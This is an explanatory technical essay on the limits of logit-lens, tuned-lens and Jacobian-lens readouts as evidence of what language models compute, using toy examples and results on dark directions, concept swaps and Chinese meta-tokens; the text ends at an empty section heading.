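# Limits of logit-lens readouts as evidence of what a language model computes

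## How a hidden state is read as words

The logit lens converts a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model holds at an intermediate stage of processing a text, into a ranked list of words. It uses the same calculation that the model performs at the end to pick its next word. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these lists as clues to what a model is computing. Two later methods, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, adjust the calculation and produce lists of the same form. Because the lists consist of ordinary words, people can easily read much more into them than the calculation supports.

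### From text to scores

A language model handles text as tokens, which are the words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks in its fixed vocabulary. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Other models split the same text differently.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process a text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector (an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them), which researchers call the residual stream. At the bottom of the stack this vector encodes little more than which token stands at that position. Each layer then reads the vector, computes an update and adds it on. If $h_\ell$ is the vector on arrival at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes, then

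$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The hidden state is the value of the residual stream at a given layer. Attention updates the stream with information from only the same and earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron updates it by transforming what has accumulated at the position itself. The last position in a prompt can therefore contain information from the whole prompt.

After the final layer, the model converts the vector into a prediction. It first rescales the vector (normalisation), then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the score, or logit, for that row's token. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

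The example throughout is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave it to one of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and the model's most likely next token was "8".

### The logit lens

The unembedding matrix normally receives a vector from the last layer. A vector from any earlier layer has the same length, though, so the multiplication goes through just as well. That is the whole trick of the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. For a hidden state $h$ from any layer, the readout is

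$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)),$$

sorted from the most probable token down. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, nostalgebraist found that these distributions moved more or less steadily towards the model's final answer as the layers went by.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make the built-in assumption easy to see. Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, the model's true output can be written in terms of any intermediate hidden state plus everything that the later layers go on to add:

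$$\text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{norm}\big(h_\ell + \textstyle\sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\big)\Big).$$

The logit lens sets that sum to zero. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on these methods, describes this as asking which token the model would produce if every later layer contributed no further update. The question has a definite answer for any hidden state, but an ordinary run never skips the later layers. Layer 20, for example, passes its vector to layer 21, and a vector suited to layer 21 is not guaranteed to give a meaningful result when multiplied by the unembedding matrix.

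Reading a hidden state as if it were the final one mostly makes sense in the last several layers, because few updates remain and the vector is already close to its final form. The approximation gets worse in earlier layers.

### Two corrections

The tuned lens starts from two faults that Belrose and colleagues identified in the assumption of zero updates. Later layers may add something that is far from zero even on average, so leaving it out can push the vector outside the range that the unembedding matrix usually handles. The coordinates also drift: a direction that encodes one thing in an early layer may encode something else, or nothing much, near the top. Their remedy is to give each layer a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, and to apply both before the unembedding:

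$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

They freeze the model and train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the resulting distribution as close as possible to the model's final output distribution. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. If $A_\ell$ is the identity matrix (which leaves every vector unchanged) and $b_\ell$ is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

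For the spider prompt, the model's final distribution at the last position ranks "8" first. Training a map to reproduce final distributions therefore favors listing "8" as early as possible, and does not favor listing "spider" along the way. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead to the output on prompts of this type.

Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, derives its matrix from how the model's final-layer vectors respond to small changes in a hidden state, with no training. A tiny change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly shifts the final-layer vector at that position, and may also shift those at later positions. For a small enough change, the shift at any position $t'$ is very nearly a fixed matrix, the Jacobian $\partial h_{\text{final},t'} / \partial h_{\ell,t}$, multiplied by the change.

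A Jacobian taken from a single prompt mixes two things together: the model's general disposition to say a word when its hidden state points a certain way, and whatever this particular text is doing with the concept. To isolate the general disposition, Gurnee and colleagues average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

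The average runs over the position $t$ where the change goes in, over every position $t'$ from there onwards where its effect comes out, and over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from material that resembles the model's training data. (In practice they usually stop one layer short of the end, measuring the effect at the penultimate layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.) The readout is then

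$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens, so the two methods differ only in whether they multiply the vector by $J_\ell$ before normalisation.

A made-up example shows how much that can matter. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "8" and (−1, −1) for "the", and there is no normalisation. A hidden state of (1, 2) gets logit-lens scores of 1 for "spider", 2 for "8" and −3 for "the", which softmax turns into about 27%, 73% and under 1%. If $J$ for this layer swaps the two coordinates, applying it to the same hidden state gives (2, 1), and "spider" becomes the top token, at about 73%.

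If "spider" ranks high in a J-lens readout, then across ordinary texts, a push in the hidden state's direction tends to make the model more likely to say "spider", either immediately or later. The J-lens uses the same averaged matrix for every prompt, so the ranking doesn't measure what the hidden state goes on to do in a particular prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues call the rows of $W_U J_\ell$ J-lens vectors. Each is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Because a model has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, combinations of these vectors can typically produce any point in the residual stream, in many different ways. The J-space is the narrower set of points that can be produced by adding a few J-lens vectors (usually no more than 25) with nonnegative weights. Most of what a hidden state contains lies outside the J-space.

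### What "spider" could be evidence for

On the example prompt, the J-lens lists "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. It is an intermediate, a value that the model would have to work out on the way to the answer without stating it. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a guide to an interactive version of the tool, notes that an open model, Qwen, also answers the spider question correctly without first writing out any reasoning. If there is a middle step, it therefore happens in the hidden states.

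The natural interpretation is that the model first identifies the animal the prompt describes and then retrieves its number of legs. This interpretation includes claims about content, use and mechanism, and a readout bears on each differently.

The claim about content is that the hidden state contains "spider". Interpretability researchers call information decodable if some readout or trained classifier can recover it from the hidden state, whether or not the model uses it. A high rank for "spider" is reasonable evidence that the state contains some decodable information, but that information may not be the concept of a spider. A state that encoded only webs, insects, or crawling things in general might also raise the score of "spider".

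The claim about use is that the model relies on "spider" to produce this answer. "Used" is stricter than "present" because a concept is used only if changing it in the hidden state changes the behaviour under study in the way one would predict. If the model uses "spider", replacing it with "ant" should change the answer to "6". A readout alone cannot establish this, because computing it does not change the model's run. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the tokens the logit lens decodes are at most information that someone can recover from the state, and the model may not compute with that information. Hidden states can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

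The claim that the model reaches "8" by a two-step lookup is stronger still. It requires one stage that turns the description into "spider" and a later stage that takes "spider" as its input and returns a number of legs. But the training data must contain many sentences about spiders, webs and eight legs, so the model could have learned to associate "legs" and "webs" directly with "8", with "spider" active but having no effect on the answer. Both routes could also run at once, each contributing part of the score. Hugging Face introduces the question by saying that "you" have to recall the spider before its legs, which is a fair description of how a person solves it, but applying that description to the model requires evidence.

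Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that those concepts are present, but not how they are bound together. The online discussion of *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* distinguishes variable interpretability, which finds the quantities a model holds, from algorithm interpretability, which finds how the model computes them. In these terms, the J-lens is a tool for variable interpretability.

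A readout can give false positives about content or about use. A false positive about content occurs when the readout includes a concept that the hidden state does not represent. For example, "spider" may be on the list when the state holds only something that correlates with spiders. A false positive about use occurs when the concept is present but plays no part in the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain. If the task were to copy the sentence word for word, "spider" might well appear in the hidden states even though the copying would not need it. According to the review, the J-lens is likely to produce many false positives, "whether from errors of the method or our misinterpretation of it". Assuming that a concept is used because it is present is a misinterpretation, and a researcher can make it even with a lens that reads content perfectly.

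The opposite error is a false negative, where the model represents or uses a concept that does not appear in the readout. Lincroft and colleagues warn non-expert readers that information the model relies on later may never show up as a top-ranked token. Whether a concept counts as appearing depends on the researcher's cut-off, because a lens ranks every token in the vocabulary. Looking only at the top token would miss "spider" in ninth place, but accepting the top hundred would include many uninformative words.

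### Probes and interventions

Researchers need other tools to test a readout. One is a probe, a separate classifier that they train on labelled hidden states to predict the label of a new one. For example, some of the states might come from texts about spiders and the rest from texts about other animals. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the hidden states, but not whether the model uses it.

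An intervention changes a hidden state while the model is running, and the remaining layers then compute from the changed state. The simplest kind uses a single direction $v$, such as the J-lens vector for "spider".

Ablation removes that direction by subtracting the hidden state's component along it:

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v.$$

If the model needs "spider" in order to answer "8", and the direction captures the concept, the answer should suffer.

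Steering adds the direction instead, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative value pushes the hidden state away from the concept. This tests whether more of the concept is enough to change the output.

Patching copies all or part of a hidden state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher replaces a hidden state in the Colosseum run with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run and checks whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".

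A coordinate swap takes two directions, such as $v_s$ for "spider" and $v_a$ for "ant", and writes the hidden state as $c_s v_s + c_a v_a$ plus a remainder perpendicular to both. It then exchanges $c_s$ and $c_a$ and leaves the remainder unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues did this at every position of the spider prompt, the model's top output changed from "8" to "6".

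## What the mathematics of the readout allows and rules out

A swap that changes "8" to "6" is a result about one model on one prompt. Some limits on readouts hold for every model, because they follow from the way a lens calculates its scores, and a toy model is enough to show them. Give it a residual stream with three dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens, with these unembedding rows:

$$w_{\text{France}} = (1, 0, 0), \qquad w_{\text{Paris}} = (1.2, 0.5, 0), \qquad w_{\text{the}} = (0, 1, 0).$$

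Suppose that the model stores a concept by adding the vector of the matching token to the residual stream, and ignore normalisation for now. If the model has stored only France, the hidden state is (1, 0, 0). "France" then scores 1, "Paris" scores 1.2 and "the" scores 0. Softmax turns these scores into about 39%, 47% and 14%, so "Paris" ranks first even though the model never stored it.

### Every vector has a top token

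A lens produces a ranked list of words for any vector, even noise or numbers typed in by hand, because any set of scores can be sorted. Gurnee and colleagues find J-lens readouts noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers, but the lens still gives a complete ranking there. A word's position at the top of the list is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the state represents that word.

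The softmax percentages are weak evidence of how well a token fits the state, because they must add up to 100% even if every token fits badly. Adding the same amount to every logit also leaves the percentages unchanged, so logits of 101, 101.2 and 100 give exactly the same percentages as 1, 1.2 and 0. For this reason, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which applies the J-lens to the model Minerva-7B, relies on differences between logits and never on a single logit.

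Differences can also be large by chance. If the state is pure noise and the scores of 100,000 tokens behave like independent draws from a bell curve, the highest score will typically be more than four standard deviations above the average, because there are so many draws. Real token scores aren't independent, since tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. The top tokens for a random state will therefore tend to have similar vectors, so a meaningless list can look as if it has a theme.

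A top rank starts to be informative when it varies with the content, for instance if "France" ranks high on texts about France and low on others. But *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to vectors that summarise whole texts and found that frequent, uninformative tokens ranked highest whatever the text was about.

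### Long vectors and close neighbours

Each logit is an inner product, which depends on two lengths and an angle:

$$w_t \cdot h = \|w_t\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_t.$$

The length of the hidden state is the same for every token, so the ranking depends on the length of each token's row and on how closely that row points in the state's direction. In the example, the "France" row points exactly in the state's direction (a cosine of 1), and the "Paris" row points slightly away from it (0.92). "Paris" still ranks higher because its row is longer. Its length is 1.3, and 1.3 × 0.92 is about 1.2.

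The obvious fix is to rank by cosine, which divides out the lengths. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes use cosines when they check for a single chosen token. This puts "France" back on top, but "Paris" is still a close second even though the state contains no "Paris". Adding half a unit of "the" is enough to reverse the order, because the state becomes (1, 0.5, 0), whose cosine is above 0.99 with "Paris" and 0.89 with "France".

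Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a realistic version of this problem in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction that means "is a capital city". A model could then answer a question about the capital of France without a two-step lookup. Nanda thinks this is unlikely to explain Claude's answers, but his reasons come from interventions, and the scores alone can't exclude it.

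Similarity is also a problem within a single token, because each token has one row for all its meanings. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-2B the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", and the logit lens scored "bug" about 20 logits above "insect". The "bug" score alone doesn't show whether the state relates to software or beetles. The researchers split each row into a sum of learned features and measured how much each feature contributed to the score. With eight features per sense, they could identify the sense of a word in new text about 90% of the time, against 41% when they shuffled the training labels. The hidden state therefore contains information about the word's sense, but the logit lens adds the features' contributions into a single score.

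### Components that leave the ranking alone

All three rows are zero in the third coordinate, so changing the state from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 5) leaves the scores at 1, 1.2 and 0. The new component makes up 96% of the state's squared length, and a later layer that uses the third coordinate would receive a very different input.

Now put normalisation back, in its simplest form, which divides the state by its length. The state (1, 0, 0) already has length 1 and doesn't change. The state (1, 0, 5) has length 5.1 and shrinks to about (0.20, 0, 0.98), so the scores fall to 0.20, 0.24 and 0. The probabilities become roughly 35% for "France", 36% for "Paris" and 29% for "the". The order is the same as before, but the model has lost nearly all its confidence. (GPT-2 and some other models also subtract the average of the entries before they rescale. That changes which directions have no effect on the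 ranking, but such directions still exist.)

Real models have so many tokens that few directions, if any, are exactly invisible in this way. The singular value decomposition, $W_U = U\Sigma V^\top$, gives a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ that measures how close the direction is to being invisible. A component of size $a$ along the $i$-th direction changes the logits by a vector of length $a\sigma_i$, so when $\sigma_i$ is tiny, even a large component barely changes them.

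At least some models use such directions, though a model could in principle leave them empty. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) examined the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in Meta's LLaMa2 models, a "dark" band, and called what he found there "dark signals". In the 13-billion-parameter version, an early layer writes a very large and almost entirely dark vector at the first token position. Attention heads have to distribute a fixed amount of attention even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant, and they put the surplus on that position, called an attention sink. Filtering out the dark band after the early layers badly damaged the model's predictions. When Cancedda kept the dark band and suppressed a different quarter of the directions after layer 12, the average loss (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

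Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found something very close to the toy example's third coordinate. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and the singular values of its unembedding matrix drop to almost zero at around the 755th. Certain neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions with near-zero singular values. They make the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the scores, and the model becomes less confident with little change in the order of the tokens. To test this, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activity and measured the effect on the model's loss, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a large part of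 the effect, and in some cases most of it. Other models, up to LLaMA2 7B, also have entropy neurons.

Cancedda concluded that the dark directions mainly maintain the attention sink, partly because swapping dark components between texts had no special effect on the loss when he left the first position intact. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, also left the first position intact, but tested specific abilities. They gave models 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, which models normally copy almost perfectly, and swapped the dark components between different sequences across four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell nearly to zero over a wide range of layers. A control swap of more visible directions, chosen to do equal damage to ordinary text prediction, left copying largely intact.

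The models were also tested on passages that contradict well-known facts. Qwen3-8B normally preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases. Shuffling the dark components among positions in layers 20 to 23 cut this to 22%, compared with 81% for the control. The model's accuracy on questions about cities that it had to answer from memory barely changed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of preferring the passage's answer fell from 83% to 65%. These results don't contradict Cancedda's measurements, because the loss on ordinary text also stayed close to normal under most of these swaps. An average over such text could therefore easily hide a severe drop in copying.

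Two states can therefore have nearly identical logit-lens lists and lead to different behaviour. This does not show that the dark directions hold hidden words, because Qwen could use them for bookkeeping that has no natural name, such as tracking where to copy from.

### Coordinates that change between layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) points out that logit-lens readouts can be unreliable because coordinates drift between layers, a problem the tuned lens is meant to correct. Suppose the toy model represents France along (0, 1, 0) in an early layer, and a later layer moves it to (1, 0, 0). Reading the early state with the logit lens gives 1 for "the", 0.5 for "Paris" and 0 for "France". This list contains both a false positive and a false negative about the state's content, and neither error can be detected from the list alone.

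Sometimes a logit-lens readout looks wrong, which at least warns the reader. On one multi-step prompt, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in lower layers it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

If $J$ swaps the first two coordinates, it maps the early state back to (1, 0, 0), and "Paris" again ranks first with a score of 1.2. The swap does not change the unembedding rows, so the problems caused by long vectors and close neighbours among them remain.

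A transformer's design doesn't require its layers to share coordinates, and Nanda finds it surprising that the logit lens works on intermediate layers at all. His tentative explanation is that many parts of the network need to read and write the same concept, so they must use a common direction. Almost any direction would work, but training on many different texts may keep reinforcing the one that leads to the model outputting the word, while other choices cancel out. Nanda also points out that the J-lens does only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's quantitative tests if it counts effects on the next token alone. Most of the measured gain comes from including effects on later tokens. Better coordinate correction is therefore only part of the J-lens's advantage, although Gurnee and colleagues judge even the single-token version better in earlier layers.

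### More tokens than dimensions

The toy vocabulary contains an exact coincidence:

$$w_{\text{Paris}} = 1.2\,w_{\text{France}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{the}}.$$

A state of (1.2, 0.5, 0) could therefore be one unit of Paris, 1.2 units of France with half a unit of "the", or a mixture of the two. The later layers receive the same three numbers in every case. Whether the state "really" contains Paris can only be a question about how the model built the state or how later layers respond to it, and we can't determine either from a list of scores for that state.

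The same equation holds for the scores. Whatever the state, the logit for "Paris" is 1.2 times the logit for "France" plus half the logit for "the", so the third logit adds no information to the other two. Real models have this redundancy on a large scale. LLaMa2 7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so 27,904 of its logits can be calculated from 4,096 suitably chosen ones. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) discusses the resulting "softmax bottleneck", which means that a model with fewer dimensions than tokens can't produce every possible distribution over its vocabulary. The redundancy also means that ten related words near the top of the list are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

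Gurnee and colleagues choose among such recipes by requiring few vectors and nonnegative weights, the restriction that defines the J-space. This often gives a different and less repetitive set of words than the top of the ranking, so the two methods can give different answers about which words a single hidden state contains. For (1.2, 0.5, 0), the method would choose "Paris" alone because that requires only one vector instead of two. If the model had in fact written "France" and "the", that answer would be wrong.

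Sparsity is therefore an assumption about the model, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Gurnee and colleagues observe that only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active at a time. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who contributed to the commentary, cite compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal that has few active parts. It shows that a space can hold many more concepts than it has dimensions without interference, provided that few are active at once. But recovery also requires that the vectors not be too similar, and those for "France" and "Paris" in the toy model are very similar. In the layers that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the sparse part also never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

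### Whether the J-lens is causal by construction

Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's training objective correlational and present their own as causal. They are right in the sense that a Jacobian measures the effects of changes, and correlation in the training texts alone cannot produce an effect that isn't there. But a J-lens score can be causal in this sense without measuring the effect a researcher wants to know about.

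A high score for "spider" concerns the model's tendency to output "spider". On the spider prompt, the researcher wants to know whether "spider" contributes to the model outputting "8", a different token.

The score also rests on an average. Suppose that pushing the state towards some direction raises the logit for "Paris" by 1 in one text out of ten and does nothing in the others. The averaged effect is 0.1, and the J-lens applies it to every prompt, including all those where the push does nothing. Or suppose that the push raises the logit by 1 in half of the texts and lowers it by 1 in the rest. The average is then zero, and the lens misses a direction that matters every single time. Copying might well work like this, because the word that a copying signal promotes depends on what came earlier in the text. (Kuleshova and colleagues studied directions that the unembedding matrix barely reads,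 and did not test whether the J-lens picks them up.)

Even on one prompt, a Jacobian describes only the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies the whole hidden state by it. Suppose a later neuron outputs $\max(0, h-2)$, where $h$ is a single number. In half of the texts, $h$ is 1, so the neuron is off and its slope is 0. In the other half, $h$ is 3 and the slope is 1. Multiplying $h$ by the average slope of 0.5 gives estimated contributions of 0.5 and 1.5. Setting $h$ to zero would change the neuron's output by 0 in the first group and by 1 in the second. The estimate is therefore too high in both groups, including the first, where setting $h$ to zero has no effect.

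Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that averaging gives up "exactness on any one prompt". The result also depends on which texts go into the average. For Ministral-3-8B, He and colleagues fitted one J-lens on English texts and another on Chinese texts, then applied both to identical hidden states. The two lenses disagreed about the top token on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while lenses fitted to different samples of the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%. When Qwen3.5-9B was asked in Chinese for the capital of the UK, one hidden state gave "London" through the English lens and the Chinese word for London through the Chinese lens.

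Both lenses found the same city in that example, which is why their disagreement is less damaging than it looks from the percentages. In the Qwen layer that produced the example, the same learned feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens on 75% of prompts. But the result does undermine inferring the language the model is working in from the language of the listed words, as Gurnee and colleagues did from English words in the readouts for a Chinese prompt.

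Nanda gives the best case for using Jacobians despite all this. The tuned lens roughly performs a regression, which learns what the final layer usually contains when an earlier layer contains the concept of basketball. It therefore picks up everything that later layers tend to compute from basketball, along with anything that accompanies it. The Jacobian measures the effect of adding an infinitesimal amount of basketball. A change that small can't switch any later neuron on or off. Nanda thinks this leaves no opportunity for further processing or association, and that a lens built on the Jacobian therefore reads only what is in the state.

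This is right about neurons that are off, but too strong as a general claim. A small change still passes through every neuron that is already on, and those neurons alter it. If later layers did nothing to the change, $J_\ell$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the J-lens would rank tokens exactly as the logit lens does. Earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, which Gurnee and colleagues cite as a precedent, uses averaged Jacobians to capture associations. Averaging over a handful of examples of the relation "plays the instrument" gives a map that produces "trumpet" from "Miles Davis". An average over a thousand assorted texts should dilute any one relation, because few of the texts involve it. Nanda's argument therefore supports expecting the J-lens to add fewer associations than the tuned lens does, though he calls the averaged Jacobian crude and expects noise in it.

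We can't determine from theory alone how often any of these errors occurs. "Paris" ranks above "France" in the toy model because the numbers were chosen to produce that result, and it would not rank above "France" in a model whose token vectors were equally long and nearly perpendicular. Qwen and Llama both use dark directions, but these directions matter far more in one model than in the other. To measure the error rate of a particular lens on a particular model, researchers need hidden states whose contents they already know.

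## Concepts that have no single-token name

A logit lens gives one score to each token in the vocabulary, so it can only name concepts that have their own token. Claude's tokenizer has a token for "spider" but none for "photosynthesis". One question in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* had photosynthesis as an unstated intermediate step, and the closest token in the J-lens readout was the fragment "phot".

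A word fragment in a readout is harder to recognise when it is also a word in its own right. On a test transcript about blackmail, the top J-lens entries were "black" and "ext" (probably the start of "extortion"). A search of the readouts for "blackmail" would find nothing, and a reader who saw "black" might think of the colour. "Prompt injection", which means planting instructions in material that a model will read, appears as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them.

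Whether a number has a single-token name depends on the tokenizer. Nanda, in his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, points out that many models have a separate token for each digit. He thinks a model like this probably has a direction for twenty-two if it computes 22 as an intermediate step, but its vocabulary has no token for 22, only for "2". Claude's tokenizer evidently has two-digit tokens, because when Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top token in the J-lens readout was 21, then 42 in later layers, then 49.

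Whole writing systems can become unreadable in this way. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji et al., 2026) studies how models convert words from one script to another. Its main illustration uses Llama-2-13B, an older Meta model, because its tokenizer has single tokens for the characters of Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Llama 3 splits those characters into bytes, so its logit-lens readouts show fragments of characters.

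### Scattered concepts and missing relations

An abstract concept may leave no recognisable fragment in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a model can store a concept as one direction that relates only loosely to many tokens. Suppose a concept's direction is the sum of 25 perpendicular token vectors of length 1, rescaled to length 1. Each of the 25 tokens then scores 0.2. If a hidden state contains one unit of this concept and 0.3 units of the vector for an unrelated token, "Tuesday", then "Tuesday" outranks all 25 tokens, even though the concept makes up 92% of the state's squared length. Searching for a sparse combination of token vectors wouldn't help much, because this concept alone would use all 25 vectors that Gurnee and colleagues normally allow for the entire state.

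Researchers sometimes find top tokens in a readout that they can't interpret. These might be noise from the averaging, concepts without single-token names, or real content that nobody has recognised. Researchers have not worked out how often each occurs, so an unreadable list of tokens is not evidence that the model's internal state is empty.

Even if every concept had its own token, a logit-lens readout would not show how the concepts are bound together. A readout of "Anna", "Ben" and "owes" is equally consistent with Anna owing Ben money and Ben owing Anna money. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model assigns roles to its concepts, or combines them under some kind of grammar.

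### One swap, sixteen questions

A token's vector can also fail to capture the concept that the token names. Gurnee and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested whether a single J-lens vector serves every calculation that uses a concept. For example, the prompts "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of" each require a different fact about France. If all three calculations use the same "France" vector, then exchanging it for the "China" vector should produce China's capital, language and continent. The exchange produced all three. The researchers made the same exchange for each prompt, at every token position across a band of intermediate layers.

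The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four concepts and four question templates in each category. Four concepts make twelve ordered pairs, so the sixteen templates gave 192 swaps. A swap succeeded only if the answer for the new concept became the model's most likely output. This happened in 76 swaps (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised the count to 101 (53%).

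Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 attempts for countries and none of 48 for number words. Swaps of months and animals together succeeded in 34 of 96 attempts, with months doing better than animals. After a failed swap, the model typically still gave the correct answer for the original concept, and the new concept's answer often ranked somewhat lower. This suggests that many swaps pushed the state in the right direction but not far enough, which would also explain why doubling the strength helped.

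Swaps failed mostly when the original concept's J-lens vector was weak in the hidden state to begin with. Gurnee and colleagues measured its strength as the cosine between the vector and the hidden state in a run without intervention. Countries had the highest values and number words the lowest. This makes sense, because a swap has little to exchange if the hidden state contains little of the "three" vector.

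Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why there is so little "three" in a state that the model uses to answer a question about three. Claude may calculate with small whole numbers outside the J-space, so that these vectors play no part. Alternatively, its working representation of three may not line up with the J-lens vector for the token "three", so that the swap changed the wrong direction. Both explanations predict low cosines, so the measurement doesn't show which is right. If the second is right, the vocabulary restriction is worse than a list of missing words would suggest, because the lens misses the concept even though "three" is in the vocabulary.

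When Claude had to report how many characters a line of text contained, swapping number vectors changed its answer from 46 to 65, so neither explanation can cover every number in every task. The failures with number words therefore don't show that number vectors are useless or that Claude worked without a representation of three. A failed swap may only mean that the researcher used the wrong vector.

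### Whole questions as single Chinese tokens

Vocabularies differ in which concepts have a single-token name. Qwen's tokenizer includes many Chinese tokens, and a few Chinese characters can express what takes several words in English. Nanda and two researchers he mentors, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, found an example while replicating the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. Four tokens appeared repeatedly in the readouts: 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence").

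The researchers first noticed the Chinese tokens in the readout at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The words could be ordinary prose, but a line break at that point suggests a song or a poem. "Song" or "poem" appeared soon after the Chinese tokens. When the researchers added text that made the meaning clear, the Chinese tokens became much less common and the genre appeared earlier.

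A wider search found the same tokens on crossword clues, tweets, wordplay, unclear short sentences and a string of gibberish. They were much rarer in Wikipedia articles. They were also fairly common in ordinary chat data, perhaps because it contains ambiguous sentences, but the researchers have not yet checked this in detail. It is also unclear whether the correct genre usually follows.

Nanda and his colleagues call these "interpretative meta-tokens" and suggest that they mark a procedure for resolving ambiguity. But a J-lens score reflects what a state tends to make the model output, and "what does this mean?" is a natural continuation after a puzzling line. The readouts would look much the same if Qwen had represented the line as puzzling without doing anything to resolve the ambiguity.

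To test whether Qwen uses the four tokens, the researchers steered against them by pushing the hidden states away from their directions. They wrote two prompts for each of three kinds of task (recognising a pun, continuing a rhyming poem, and responding to the hint "(wordplay)") and collected 50 responses per prompt. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun on "beat", but in a steered run it praised the egg's nutritional value instead. A language model judged how often the responses recognised the context, counting only coherent, on-topic responses. Recognition dropped more when the researchers steered against the four tokens, which they take as suggestive evidence that Qwen uses them.

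The evidence is thin, and Nanda presents it as preliminary. The researchers hand-picked all six prompts because the Chinese tokens were prominent in them, though they did not select the prompts for their response to steering. They also hand-picked the sample responses. Steering at any single position did not work, and ablating the tokens' directions had little effect. Nanda expects ablation to be weak in general because an imprecise vector removes only part of a concept, but steering with an imprecise vector also adds the vector's errors to the state.

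Those errors are more worrying because, for each prompt and vector, the researchers used the largest steering strength at which Qwen remained coherent. A slightly damaged model might well stop detecting puns long before it stops writing good sentences. Nanda acknowledges that it is hard to rule out that steering is just breaking the model, and that the tokens might be a sign of confusion or a by-product of resolving the ambiguity. His best guess is still that the tokens reflect something real.

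He also suspects that English-language models have similar representations that single-token vectors can't reach. If so, a readout from such a model would have no entry for "what does this sentence mean?", and nobody would notice. Six prompts on Qwen show how easily a change of vocabulary can change what researchers find to investigate, but they can't test his suspicion about English-language models.

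### Whether multilingual models think in English

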